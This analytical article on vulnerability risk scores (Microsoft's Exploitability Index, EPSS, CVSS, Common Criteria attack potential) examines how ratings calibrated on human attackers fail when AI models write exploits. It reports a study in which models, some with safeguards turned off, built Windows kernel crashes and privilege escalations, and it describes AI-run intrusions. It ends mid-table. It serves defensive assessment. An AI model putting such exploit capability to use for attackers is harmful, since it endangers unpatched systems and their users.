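# Risk scores calibrated on human attackers, and how they fail when the attacker is an AI

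## What a risk score measures and how it depends on the attacker

A security risk score is a number or label that helps a defender decide which weaknesses to deal with first. Microsoft, for example, rated exploitation as "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of 21 Windows flaws from January and February 2026. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, triggered 13 of those 14.

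Software companies publish such scores for the flaws they fix, banks and websites compute them for payments and logins, and makers of synthetic DNA check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. Until recently, the designers of these schemes assumed that the attacker was a person, with a person's skill, working hours and budget. Ratings based on that assumption may mislead when an AI model does the skilled work. How much they mislead depends on what the score measures and how assumptions about the attacker became part of it.

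A CVE is a publicly catalogued software vulnerability with its own identifier. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to gain something the attacker should not have, such as another user's data or control of the machine. A proof of concept (PoC) is code that triggers a vulnerability, for example by causing a crash, without necessarily giving the attacker control. A PoC can fall far short of an exploit. Microsoft notes in its documentation that a flaw that could in principle let an outsider run programs on a machine may be easy to trigger, but with only a crash as the result. However, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, defines a PoC as code that would allow exploitation. A report that a model "produced a PoC" can therefore mean a crash in one document and something close to a break-in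 in another. In the Windows test, it meant at least a crash.

An N-day is a vulnerability that is public but not yet patched on every system. A zero-day is one that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. The Windows flaws were N-days. Defenders have limited time to patch an N-day, because the published fix shows attackers where the flaw is while many machines still lack the fix.

### Severity, feasibility and likelihood

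Severity is how bad a successful attack would be. When Microsoft rates the severity of its updates, it assumes that exploitation succeeds. The best-known severity scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, maintains the scale, and its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns in a section heading that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". However, the base score partly reflects how difficult an attack is, including whether the attacker needs an account on the system beforehand.

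Feasibility is how hard the attack would be. Attack-potential scales measure it directly by adding up points for the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs. CISA calls roughly the same property "exploitable" and includes the skill an attacker needs among its factors.

Likelihood is the probability of an attack, and it means little unless the target and period are specified. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that a CVE is exploited within 30 days. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, tells its staff that this is the chance of any attempt on some system somewhere, not the chance of an attack on their own systems. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, converted the 30-day probability *p* to a one-year probability with the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^(365/30), on the admittedly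 naive assumption that *p* stays constant. For the 113 flaws they examined, the median rose from about 3% to 35%.

In practice, a flaw can rank high on one of these properties and low on another. Microsoft points out that attackers may never exploit a flaw even if they could do so reliably. Hellsten and colleagues cite a study of roughly 132,000 scored vulnerabilities that found no clear correlation between severity and likelihood. They also cite *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* by Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), who ran 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities through four systems and found only five that made the top 100 in all of them. Hellsten and colleagues do not take such disagreement as proof that one of the systems is wrong, since each measures something different. One of the four, SSVC, is a decision scheme that outputs a recommended action, from "Track" up to "Act", rather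 than a probability or a severity.

Confusing the properties leads to bad criticism as well as bad patching. In an opinion article for TechRadar, a governance director at the software security firm Black Duck argues that CVSS estimates likelihood on the assumption that attackers need skill and time, and that AI has removed the need for either. The worry about skill and time is fair, but CVSS does not estimate likelihood, as the director partly concedes by writing that it was not built to predict attacker behaviour. A better criticism is that many security teams read "hard to attack" as "we have time".

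### Three ways a human attacker enters a score

A risk score depends on the attacker most visibly when it relies on an expert's judgment of effort. Microsoft's Exploitability Index rates how likely a patched vulnerability is to be exploited, using four values. "Less likely" means that an attacker would probably have difficulty writing the exploit code, because it requires expertise or sophisticated timing, or gives varied results. The index also considers recent attack trends, so it mixes feasibility with likelihood, but someone still has to decide what counts as difficult, and for whom. Microsoft describes its method as similar to the one outside security researchers use when they take apart each month's updates, and Xiao and colleagues call the resulting rating "calibrated to human researchers". Human researchers were a sensible standard for a long time. In a 2020 analysis by the security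 firm Mandiant, which Xiao and colleagues cite, 16 of 25 N-days took attackers a month or more to exploit.

The assumption of a human attacker is less explicit in a model trained on past attacks. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, built the third version of EPSS from 6.4 million records of exploitation activity between July 2016 and December 2022. The model's 1,477 inputs describe the flaws and the attention they have drawn: the vendor, the age, published exploit code, mentions on Twitter. None of the inputs describes the attacker, but the records reflect which targets people chose. Jacobs and colleagues included the vendor's name partly because they suspected that attackers favour products with many users. If that preference comes from the cost of human labour, the model has implicitly learned something about that cost. Many fraud scores,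 which estimate how likely a payment, login or application is to be fraudulent or automated, learn from past cases in the same way.

Other systems list known threats. CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog only if it has a CVE identifier, a clear remedy and reliable evidence that someone has exploited it or tried to. Scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not count. CISA's definition refers to malicious code used "by an individual", although an attack by an AI agent would presumably qualify. The catalog contains no estimates of effort or probability that could become outdated, but it can fall behind if attackers start using flaws faster than CISA can confirm and add them. Biosecurity screening lists, which name dangerous organisms, toxins or sequences, also provide no warning of unlisted threats.

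### People helped by AI, and AI acting alone

For the purposes of these scores, an attacker is an AI if an AI model does the skilled work of the attack, whether a person directs it or it acts alone. A person who does the skilled work faster with a chatbot's help is still a human attacker.

Most of the published cases involve considerable human effort. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database, held 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026. Its compilers classed 197 as AI assisting a human, 67 as semi-autonomous and 25 as AI running on its own. All five entries for 2023 involve faked voices or faces. The combined share of semi-autonomous and autonomous attacks has since grown quickly, from none of the 27 attacks in 2024 to 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026. These are counts of published reports, so growing interest in stories about AI hackers would also increase them.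 The compilers consider the AI involvement confirmed in 146 of the 289 cases.

Two cases from autumn 2026 differ in how much humans controlled the attacks. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who targeted an estimated 62 organisations with AI workflows that a human approved. In November, Google's threat analysts reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time" (Markovic, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). The autonomy covered only one stage of that operation. Russian comments in a configuration file and an apparent interest in French websites suggest that a person set the system up with some idea of what they wanted from it.

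Skill and attention limit an attacker separately. An AI that writes exploits for a person who approves each step removes the need for expertise, but the person can still approve only so many steps in a day. Without that person, the limits are money and computing power. A score that assumes skill is scarce can therefore fail in both cases, while one that assumes working hours are limited can fail mainly when the AI acts without human approval.

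### Calibration, discrimination and distribution shift

A risk score can go wrong in different ways that need different repairs. Suppose, for example, that a scheme gives 1,000 flaws a 1% chance of attack in the coming month and 100 others a 20% chance. If the scores are right, attackers will go after about 10 flaws in the large group and 20 in the small one, or 30 in all. Patching the 100 high-scored flaws in time would then stop two thirds of the attacks by fixing one eleventh of the flaws.

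Calibration is the agreement between a score's stated probabilities and how often the event happens. The first EPSS paper, *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), describes it the same way: of the flaws the model gives a 20% chance of exploitation, 20% should be exploited. Discrimination is a score's ability to rank the items attackers will choose above those they will not. Distribution shift is a change in the world that makes past data a poor guide to future cases. The arrival of AI attackers could be such a change and could take more than one form.

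| Invented case | 1,000 low-scored flaws | 100 high-scored flaws | Expected attacks | Share stopped by patching the high group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores are right | 1%, so 10 attacks | 20%, so 20 attacks | 30 | two thirds |
| Every rate doubles | 2%, so 20 attacks | 40%, so 40 attacks | 60 | two thirds |
| Only the low group rises | 4%, so 40 attacks | 20%, so 20 attacks | 60 | one third |

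When every rate doubles, the predicted probabilities are too low by a factor of two, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to budget for losses. The ranking doesn't change, and the patching rule still stops two thirds of the attacks. When only the low group's rate rises, the total is again 60, but the same rule stops one third of the attacks and 40 get through, up from 10 before the increase. Each high-scored flaw is still more likely to draw an attack than a low-scored one, but five times as likely instead of 20.

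The second kind of damage is also harder for a defender to notice. Jacobs and colleagues measure a patching strategy by its efficiency (the share of patched flaws that attackers exploit) and its coverage (the share of exploited flaws that the team has patched). In the hypothetical case where attackers exploit more of the low-scoring flaws, efficiency stays at 20% while coverage falls by half. A team that reviews only the flaws it patched would wrongly conclude that its strategy still works as well as before.

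Correcting the probabilities doesn't fix this. Relabeling the low group from 1% to 4% would restore calibration completely, but patching the high group would still stop only one third of the attacks. The score can't be used to separate the 40 dangerous flaws in the low group from the 960 harmless ones without new information. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the company's June 2026 announcement of a new EPSS version, treats ranking and calibration separately. On a measure that rewards good ranking, the new model scored 0.633, against 0.514 for its predecessor. The company says it also refined calibration but gives no figure.

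AI could plausibly increase attacks on the low group in particular. Finding a flaw, building an exploit and testing it take about the same effort whether the software has a thousand users or a billion, so attackers have concentrated on widely used systems. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents reduce this effort enough to make small and poorly maintained software worth attacking. This argument is based on incentives and would need to be confirmed by attack records.

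### Capability and observed attacks

Showing that an AI can attack something does not show that attackers do. This distinction predates AI attackers. Jacobs and colleagues counted 24,133 CVEs with published exploit code, and their sensors recorded exploitation activity against 12,243 CVEs in six and a half years. Even if all 12,243 had public exploit code, almost 12,000 other CVEs with public code had no recorded exploitation in that period. Overall, 6.4% of published vulnerabilities had a recorded exploitation attempt.

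Xiao and colleagues have reason to stress what their model can do, but they acknowledge that, beyond writing the exploit, attackers need time and resources to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) disagreed about how much these other demands matter. Some expected faster exploit development to produce many more attempts per attacker. Others thought that each extra attempt increases the risk of getting caught and adds infrastructure to maintain, so technical speed would not be the limiting factor. The experts roughly agreed that modest AI capabilities would bring real but limited gains, but they disagreed more about the effects of more capable AI.

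Different scores therefore need different evidence to show that they are wrong. A laboratory result like the Windows one can show that a feasibility rating is out of date, because the rating estimates how difficult a task is and the model has done a task rated as difficult. That result alone can't show that a likelihood score is wrong; that requires records of real attacks. Neither kind of evidence has much effect on a severity score, which assumes that the attack succeeds.

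The attack records are incomplete because most sensors detect only attacks for which someone has written a signature. Jacobs and colleagues also warn that their sensors mainly monitor internet-facing networks and are poorly suited to industrial systems, medical devices and household gadgets. A lack of recorded attacks on such equipment is weak evidence that nobody is attacking it. If AI does make neglected software worth attacking, some of the first attacks may well occur where the sensors detect least.

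## Microsoft's Exploitability Index and its test against an AI model

Microsoft publishes Exploitability Index ratings with its monthly security updates. Customers use the ratings to decide which updates to install first, which has become harder as the releases have grown. Microsoft fixed 1,093 flaws on one day in November 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), compared with an average of around 100 a month a year earlier. Few organisations can treat a thousand fixes as equally urgent, so a label that lets them postpone most of those fixes has a large effect on which flaws stay unpatched.

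### Four ratings and two inputs

Microsoft bases its four ratings on current exploitation trends and on the cost and reliability of building a working exploit. It identifies the trends from its monitoring data about attacks on a particular type of flaw in a particular product. Its analysts judge cost and reliability by studying the flaw itself.

| Value | Label | Difficulty of an exploit | Attack record | Advice to customers |
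|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exploitation Detected | Not part of the definition | Someone has exploited this flaw | Highest priority |
| 1 | Exploitation More Likely | An attacker could write an exploit that works consistently | Attackers have exploited this type of flaw before | Higher priority |
| 2 | Exploitation Less Likely | An attacker would probably have difficulty writing the exploit | No recent trend of attacks on this type | Install, but may rank lower |
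| 3 | Exploitation Unlikely | A working exploit is unlikely to appear in real attacks, and its effect would be more limited | No known attacks on this type | May come after the month's other updates |

The definitions of "more likely" and "less likely" each combine a judgment about how hard a flaw is to exploit with an observation about whether attackers have targeted that type of flaw. Neither definition fits a flaw that is easy to exploit but belongs to a type attackers have been ignoring, so an analyst must choose the closer label. Such flaws could become common if AI models make exploits easier to write, because the difficulty would fall immediately and the attack record would change only later, if at all.

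Microsoft's definition of "less likely" joins expertise, timing and varied results with "and/or". One flaw can therefore get the label because only a few specialists could write the exploit, and another because the exploit would work only on some attempts, however skilled its author. The published ratings don't include the reason. In Microsoft's *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026), the exploitability column contains only a label, such as "Exploitation Less Likely", so an outsider can't tell how many of the low ratings depend on scarce expertise.

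Exploitability also depends on money. In explaining how the index relates to its severity ratings, Microsoft notes that an attack on a flaw with low exploitability may succeed only if a dedicated attacker puts a lot of resources into it. An attacker who can rent an AI model to do the skilled work needs fewer resources, even if the flaw hasn't changed.

Unlike EPSS, the index gives no probabilities. "Less likely" could mean a 1% or a 10% chance of exploitation, so nobody can check the label's calibration in the strict sense. Xiao and colleagues use the term more loosely when they call the ratings "calibrated to human researchers". They mean that the analysts who assign the ratings judge difficulty with human attackers in mind. It is still possible to check whether attackers exploit higher-rated flaws more often than lower-rated ones, and whether the stated grounds for a rating are true.

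Microsoft gives most flaws a low rating. It fixed 83 in March 2026, and CyberScoop (2026) reported that the company described six of them as more likely to be exploited and none as under attack. Up to 77 therefore received one of the two lowest labels, a group large enough that even a small rise in its exploitation rate would matter.

A flaw with a very high severity score can also get a low exploitability rating. In June 2026 Microsoft fixed a flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, that had a CVSS score of 9.8. It let an outsider run code with full control of a machine, without an account or any action by the user. Microsoft rated exploitation "less likely". The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports from researchers, was sceptical of that rating in its monthly review, which CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republished.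 The reviewer called the flaw "wormable", meaning that an attack could spread from machine to machine by itself. Experts can therefore disagree about how likely an attack is even when AI is not involved.

### Why ratings stop changing after the first month

Microsoft corrects a rating if new information arrives in the first month after release, but not if it arrives later. This is because the index exists to help customers prioritize the current month's updates, and most customers have already made those decisions by the time the month ends.

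New information about a flaw can arrive within weeks of its rating. On 14 April 2026 Microsoft fixed a flaw in the Windows Shell, which displays files and folders, and treated it as relatively low risk, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Confirms Windows Flaw Is Being Exploited After Incomplete Patch* (2026). The flaw had a CVSS score of 4.3 and resulted from an incomplete fix in February. Before the end of April, Microsoft revised its advisory to say that attackers were exploiting it, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

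But attackers have often needed longer than a month. Xiao and colleagues note that WannaCry, the 2017 attack that spread through unpatched Windows machines, came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. Under the current rule, the flaw's rating would have been final by then. The rating would also be final before the first exploit for any Microsoft flaw that takes as long to exploit as most of the N-days in Mandiant's 2020 analysis.

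If exploits appear within hours of a patch, more of the first attacks will happen during the month when Microsoft still corrects its ratings. But more of them will also happen before customers have acted on the original rating, so the correction will help fewer people. The one-month limit suits organisations that patch promptly better than it suits operators of factory control systems and medical devices. These operators often have to wait for a fixed maintenance window, so a correction in the third month could still change what they do.

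Corrections are also rarer because Microsoft doesn't change a rating when someone publishes exploit code that matches the existing assessment. By definition, an attacker could create exploit code for a flaw rated "less likely", so a published exploit might not be enough to change that rating. Anthropic tested flaws from January and February and published its results in June, when all 21 ratings were already final under Microsoft's rules.

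### The N-day study

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested several of the company's models on 21 elevation-of-privilege flaws in the Windows kernel. Someone who can already run programs on a machine with an ordinary user's rights can use such a flaw to gain full control of it. The team chose this class because a grading program can check whether an account's rights have changed. Microsoft disclosed all 21 flaws after the models' knowledge cutoff dates, so the models could not have learned about them in training.

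Each model received what an attacker would have on the day of the patch: the compiled old and new versions of the software, analysis files made from them, and Microsoft's public advisory. It had no source code or network access. It made three attempts at each flaw, and one success was enough.

To grade an attempt, the team's software rebuilt the submitted code and ran it from an ordinary account on a fresh virtual machine. A crash counted as a PoC, and gaining full system rights counted as an escalation. An AI grader then reran the code to catch cheating and rule out crashes unrelated to the flaw. The grading was therefore independent of the model being tested, but not of Anthropic.

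Mythos Preview made PoCs for 18 of the 21 flaws. The first took 31 minutes, and all 18 were ready within six hours for about $2,200 in usage fees, or roughly $120 each. It also produced full privilege escalations for eight flaws at a cost of $15,700, or just under $2,000 each. The team also ran the company's public models with their safeguards turned off. Opus 4.8 made PoCs for 15 flaws, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 made them for 13 each. None of the public models completed an escalation, although Opus 4.8 came close on several attempts.

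Press reports differ on how long the eight escalations took. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) says the longest took 5.7 hours, while SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation* says all eight were finished within 18 hours. Both figures could be right if SecurityWeek's is a sum over several runs, but neither article explains its number. Both are shorter than a typical patch rollout. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates automatically, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

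The team ran a similar test on 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, this time with source code. Mythos Preview made 14 PoCs and turned eight into working exploits in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. These exploits worked against a standalone version of the engine and might not work against the full browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, doesn't use Microsoft's index, so the results are evidence only of the model's skill and not of how well the ratings hold up.

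The Firefox results do help show how much success depends on luck, which the Windows test leaves open. When the team gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts at each of the 18 Firefox flaws, it produced a PoC every time for seven of them. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. An attacker with Mythos Preview would therefore often succeed on the first try, at least in producing a crash.

### How the results compare with Microsoft's ratings

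Mythos Preview produced 13 PoCs for the 14 flaws that Microsoft had rated "less likely" or "unlikely", and five for the seven flaws with higher ratings. It also completed a full escalation for one flaw rated "unlikely".

Xiao and colleagues don't publish the ratings of the other seven flaws with escalations. But if the model completed escalations only for flaws it could also use to cause a crash, at most five of the eight came from the higher-rated group, so at least three came from the lower-rated one.

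| Microsoft's rating | Flaws | PoCs | Full escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less likely or unlikely | 14 | 13 | between 3 and 8 |
| Higher ratings | 7 | 5 | between 0 and 5 |
| All | 21 | 18 | 8 |

On PoCs, the model did slightly better with the flaws supposed to be harder, succeeding on 93% of the lower-rated group and 71% of the higher-rated one. This difference could easily be due to chance, because if the model's three failures had fallen on flaws at random, two or more would have landed in the higher-rated group about a quarter of the time. These results are not evidence that Microsoft's ratings predicted which flaws the model could use to cause a crash, but 21 flaws are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

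The escalations matter more, but the published numbers don't show how the eight were split between the two groups, and different splits support opposite conclusions. If three were in the lower-rated group and five in the higher-rated one, the model would have fully exploited 21% of the lower-rated flaws and 71% of the others, and Microsoft's ranking would have worked well even against an AI attacker. If all eight were in the lower-rated group, the ranking would have been backwards. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of escalations in each group.

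### From cheap exploits to a wrong rating

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the ratings may need to change as models like Mythos Preview become widely available. A bolder version of the argument is that Microsoft gives a flaw a low rating because few people have the expertise to exploit it, but an AI model now supplies that expertise for about $2,000, so attackers are more likely to exploit the flaw than its rating suggests.

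The claim about expertise is plausible for many "less likely" ratings, given how Microsoft defines them. But the result of 13 out of 14 is weak evidence that the analysts overestimated the difficulty, because it counts crashes, and Microsoft distinguishes between triggering a vulnerability and achieving its full effect. Its definition of "unlikely" even allows that someone might release code that triggers the flaw and causes abnormal behaviour, so a crash is consistent with it. The single escalation of an "unlikely" flaw is harder to reconcile with the definition, because Microsoft expected a more limited effect and the model gained full control of the machine.

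A crash can fall far short of an exploit. Opus 4.8, one of the older models, crashed 15 of the machines but took control of none. The team set up the Windows machine to crash immediately on a memory error, which makes a PoC easier to recognise than it would be on an ordinary computer. In the Firefox test, the grader confirmed that each PoC crashed the unpatched version and left the patched one running. Xiao and colleagues describe no such comparison for Windows, where they relied on the AI grader to exclude unrelated crashes.

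A PoC still helps an attacker. Xiao and colleagues consider it one of the hardest steps towards an exploit, because it proves that its author has found the flaw and can reach it on demand. But press coverage has blurred the difference between PoCs and exploits. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* credits the model with exploits for 18 of the Windows flaws, more than twice the real number, and notes that Microsoft had given 14 of the flaws low ratings. A reader would naturally conclude that the model had exploited nearly all of those 14.

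The study also didn't test experienced human researchers on the same 21 flaws, with the same materials and a deadline. A good human team might have crashed only four of the 14. It might also have crashed 13 in a few days, as the AI model did, in which case the ratings were too low for human attackers as well and AI has only made the error easier to exploit. Without that comparison, the study can show that the flaws are within reach of an AI model, but not how much the ratings depend on the assumption of a human attacker.

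The $2,000 price is low if the alternative is several weeks of a specialist's time, but it covers only the model's usage fees. It excludes the work of the Anthropic engineers who built the test environment, prepared the analysis files and wrote the grader, although the team describes the set-up as deliberately minimal. Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person without specialist skills could now exploit a whole month of patches "in a single afternoon". Their own results are more modest, since the model exploited eight of 21 flaws from two months of patches, all of one class, and experts ran the test.

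A criminal with $2,000 also could not simply buy an escalation from Mythos Preview, because in spring 2026 Anthropic offered the model only to approved organisations. The public models available to criminals produced no Windows escalations, even with their safeguards off. The limit on access was never likely to last. Microsoft's *Strengthening secure software at global scale* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that such capability would not remain unique to one model or company, and Axios reported in June that some open-source models were already finding bugs about as well as Mythos. Finding a bug differs from exploiting a known one, but the two tasks need much of the same knowledge.

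The step from cheap exploits to more attacks is the least certain of the three, because the index forecasts what attackers will do, and the cost of an exploit is only one of its two inputs. The other is whether attackers have recently shown interest in that type of flaw. If they haven't, that half of the "less likely" definition remains true even after a model has written an exploit. An elevation-of-privilege flaw also helps only an attacker who is already running code on the machine. To use one of the eight exploits, an intruder would first need a stolen password, a successful phishing email or a second flaw.

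Attackers may also have little use for more exploits. An intruder who wants full control of a Windows machine needs one working exploit, and a second adds little unless the first stops working. Even if exploits for dozens of flaws were easy to produce, attackers could therefore use only the few that work most reliably on the most machines. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) finds that real exploitation concentrates in a small, high-impact subset of flaws. *Patch Tuesday 2026* (KBY Technologies, 2026) counts 21 Microsoft flaws marked as exploited in 2026 up to the end of November, compared with 23 in 2025.

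But attackers may concentrate on a few flaws partly because each new exploit used to take weeks of skilled work. If the cost of an exploit falls to $2,000, an attacker can afford to switch to a fresh flaw every month, while most machines are still unpatched, instead of relying on an old exploit that works on fewer machines each week. Attacks would then spread over more flaws, including some with low ratings. Both accounts are reasonable, and a laboratory test can't show which is right.

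The study undermines the part of a low rating that rests on cost. For at least one flaw, and probably for three or more, Microsoft's analysts expected considerable difficulty or a limited effect, but a model achieved full control for about the price of a good laptop. A rating based mainly on expected difficulty is therefore out of date for any attacker who can use such a model, though the study gives little reason to change one based mainly on attackers' lack of interest or on an exploit that works only some of the time.

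### The sample and the developer's role

The sample is small and wasn't random. All 14 low-rated flaws came from one component, one class of flaw and one two-month period. Even if they had been randomly selected from all low-rated flaws, 13 successes in 14 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 66% to nearly 100%. The class is common. Krebs on Security counted 535 flaws that could give an attacker higher privileges among the 1,093 that Microsoft fixed in November 2026, though many of those will lie outside the kernel. The study contains no Windows flaws that let an outsider break in over a network, which are often the ones defenders worry about most.

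Microsoft publishes one exploitability rating per flaw, based on the version of Windows at greatest risk. The team tested a single version, which might have deserved a lower rating than the published one but never a higher one. An unusually vulnerable version of Windows therefore can't explain the model's successes against low-rated flaws.

Anthropic tested its own product, and it benefits commercially from a reputation for powerful models. It also chose the flaws, built the grader and decided which results to publish. The mechanical grading limits how much this could have distorted the counts, since a virtual machine either crashes or doesn't. Xiao and colleagues also report many failures, including 13 flaws for which their best model produced no escalation. A larger problem is that they don't name the flaws, so outside researchers can't confirm Microsoft's ratings for the sample or rerun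 the test on exactly the same flaws. They also can't tell from the study whether attackers later exploited any of the 14 flaws that Microsoft had rated low, which would be the most direct test of those ratings.

### Microsoft's position and newer models

Neither Axios nor SecurityWeek carried a response from Microsoft to the finding about its ratings, but the company had considered the underlying problem before the study appeared. It had early access to Mythos Preview, and in April 2026 a vice president of its security response centre wrote that recent models, combined with advanced security tools, could find vulnerabilities at a level approaching that of experienced human researchers. About a month before the study, Microsoft acknowledged in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* that patches "can be studied and reasoned about faster". It also said that it was not changing its criteria for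 deciding when a flaw needs a fix, and it directed customers to the Exploitability Index as one of several signals for setting priorities.

Microsoft kept the index in the same form after the study. Its monthly release notes used the usual labels on 9 June, the day after Anthropic published its results, and in September the documentation still listed the same four values and mentioned "expertise" in the definition of "less likely". In October Microsoft began grouping flaws into "risk cohorts", but it called them exploratory and told customers that they "do not replace the assessment of individual CVEs", according to Zero Day Initiative's *The October 2026 Security Update Review* (2026). Microsoft's analysts could already be taking AI into account when they judge what would be difficult, even under the unchanged definitions, because these refer to "an attacker" without specifying a human one.

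Microsoft has put its visible effort into other measures. In a post on Windows 11, it described using AI to shorten the time between discovering a flaw and delivering a tested fix. If customers install fixes promptly, faster delivery shortens the time they depend on the ratings, which helps whether or not the ratings are right. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender Vulnerability Management gets a smarter exposure score* reports that Defender Vulnerability Management, one of Microsoft's security products, now estimates the likelihood of exploitation partly from EPSS.

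Models have also improved since the study. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had scored 83.8% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of AI systems' ability to work with known vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 84.5%. Systems built around such models scored higher, with 97.0% for one from the security company TrendAI, which published the comparison, and 91.0% for one from Microsoft. These scores make it less likely that Mythos Preview's results mark the limit of what an attacker's model can do, but they don't replicate the Windows result. TrendAI's system, for example, works from a description of the vulnerability and the source code, which Anthropic's models did not have for Windows, and the benchmark scores have no connection to Microsoft's ratings.

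## Point scales for attacker effort in product certification

Laboratories that certify security products must record the reasons for their ratings as points on a public scale, so readers can see how much of a rating depends on human skill and working time. Microsoft, by contrast, publishes its exploitability ratings without the reasons for them.

The main scale, called attack potential, comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. A laboratory tries to break the product, and a certification body decides whether it passes. The evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), defines the scale. ISO/IEC 18045 has the same content, according to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a guide from the evaluation laboratory atsec. Carmakers use a variant of the scale from ISO/SAE 21434, their industry's cybersecurity standard. According to *Automotive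 Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), a UN regulation requires a cybersecurity risk assessment before a vehicle type can be approved, so these ratings affect cars on the road.

### Five factors and their points

An evaluator scores an attack on five factors and adds up the points. Elapsed time is how long the attacker takes to find the flaw, develop a method and carry out the attack. Expertise is general technical skill, while knowledge means inside information about the product. The window of opportunity reflects how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack uses up.

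| Factor | Common Criteria | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two to six months; longer 19 | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | Same |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | Same points, slightly different labels |
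| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | Same |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | Same |

The point total determines a band. The Common Criteria bands describe how capable the attacker must be, while the car standard's bands describe how feasible the attack is, so "High" means a hard attack under the Common Criteria and an easy one under the car standard.

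| Total points | Attack potential required (Common Criteria) | Attack feasibility (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | Very low |

A manufacturer chooses in advance which attackers its product should withstand. If the laboratory finds a successful attack worth 21 points, the product fails the top level, which requires resistance to attackers with High potential. It can still pass the level below, and the laboratory then records the flaw as a "residual vulnerability". A certified product may therefore have known weaknesses that the evaluators considered too difficult for those attackers to exploit.

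The definitions explicitly describe a human attacker. The manual distinguishes laymen, proficient persons and experts by what they know, and it adds "multiple experts" for attacks that need expert skill in separate fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. If an attacker pays for an AI model instead of learning a skill, the attack scores fewer points, and the scale does not count the payment because money is not one of its factors.

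### A worked example from a car

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026), from Ohio State University, shows how the arithmetic works by comparing two attacks on the same function of a simulated vehicle. The physical effects were almost identical, although only one attacker had the manufacturer's confidential design data.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
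|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With confidential design data | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 21 | Low |
| Without it | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | High |

Removing the need for design data cut 13 points and raised feasibility by two bands. Because the impact was severe in both cases, the standard's risk value rose from 3 to its maximum of 5.

The study shows how much a rating can change when attackers no longer need one scarce resource, though it is not about AI attackers. The knowledge factor accounts for only seven of the 13 points, and losing only those would have left a total of 14, or medium feasibility. The other six came from a shorter preparation time and from replacing an expert with a proficient person, which was possible because the second method relies on standard statistical techniques. The manual acknowledges that the factors are not independent and that expertise, for example, can substitute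 for time. An AI model that supplies expertise would probably save time too, so the rating could fall by more than the expertise points. The exact totals are less certain because the two researchers rated their own attack, and other raters might have assigned different points.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

The Common Criteria manual gives the whole attack one score, but the smart-card industry splits the effort in two. Its rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

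Identification is the effort needed to create the attack and show that it works. It ends with a script, a step-by-step description of the attack. Exploitation is the effort needed to repeat the attack on another copy of the product, and the evaluator assumes that a different attacker does this using the script. Organisations that rely on the certificates wanted the distinction because they need to know how much effort an attack will take once someone has published the script. The evaluator scores the two parts separately and adds the results.

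| Factor and level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time: under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| Under one month | 3 | 6 |
| Over one month | 5 | 8 |
| Over four months (special cases) | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise: layman | 0 | 0 |
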